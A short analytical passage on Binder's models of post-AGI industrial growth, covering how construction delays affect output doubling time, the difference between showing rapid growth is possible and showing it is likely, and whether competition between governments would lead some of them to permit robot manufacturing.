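The same distinction applies to construction. In Binder's first model, an average delay of two years for buildings lengthens the doubling time only from 0.88 to about 1.4 years. This supports the claim, in the summary of his interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But the delay still postpones the first output from new buildings by two years, so fast growth later would not help a government that needed the robots in the first year.

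Binder's tables give the fastest growth that present methods allow if owners reinvest nearly everything and governments let them build. They don't give the probability of any of this. The person who reposted the same interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said "very little about its likelihood".

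Binder replies that governments would compete. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build next door, and if the United States held back, China could gain a far larger industrial base. He thinks some government would eventually allow the robots because the profits would be so large. This argument is persuasive over a decade or two but weaker over a single year, because the place that allowed them would also need power, suppliers and trained workers. Its government might also change its mind, as Texas did about data centers in 2026.
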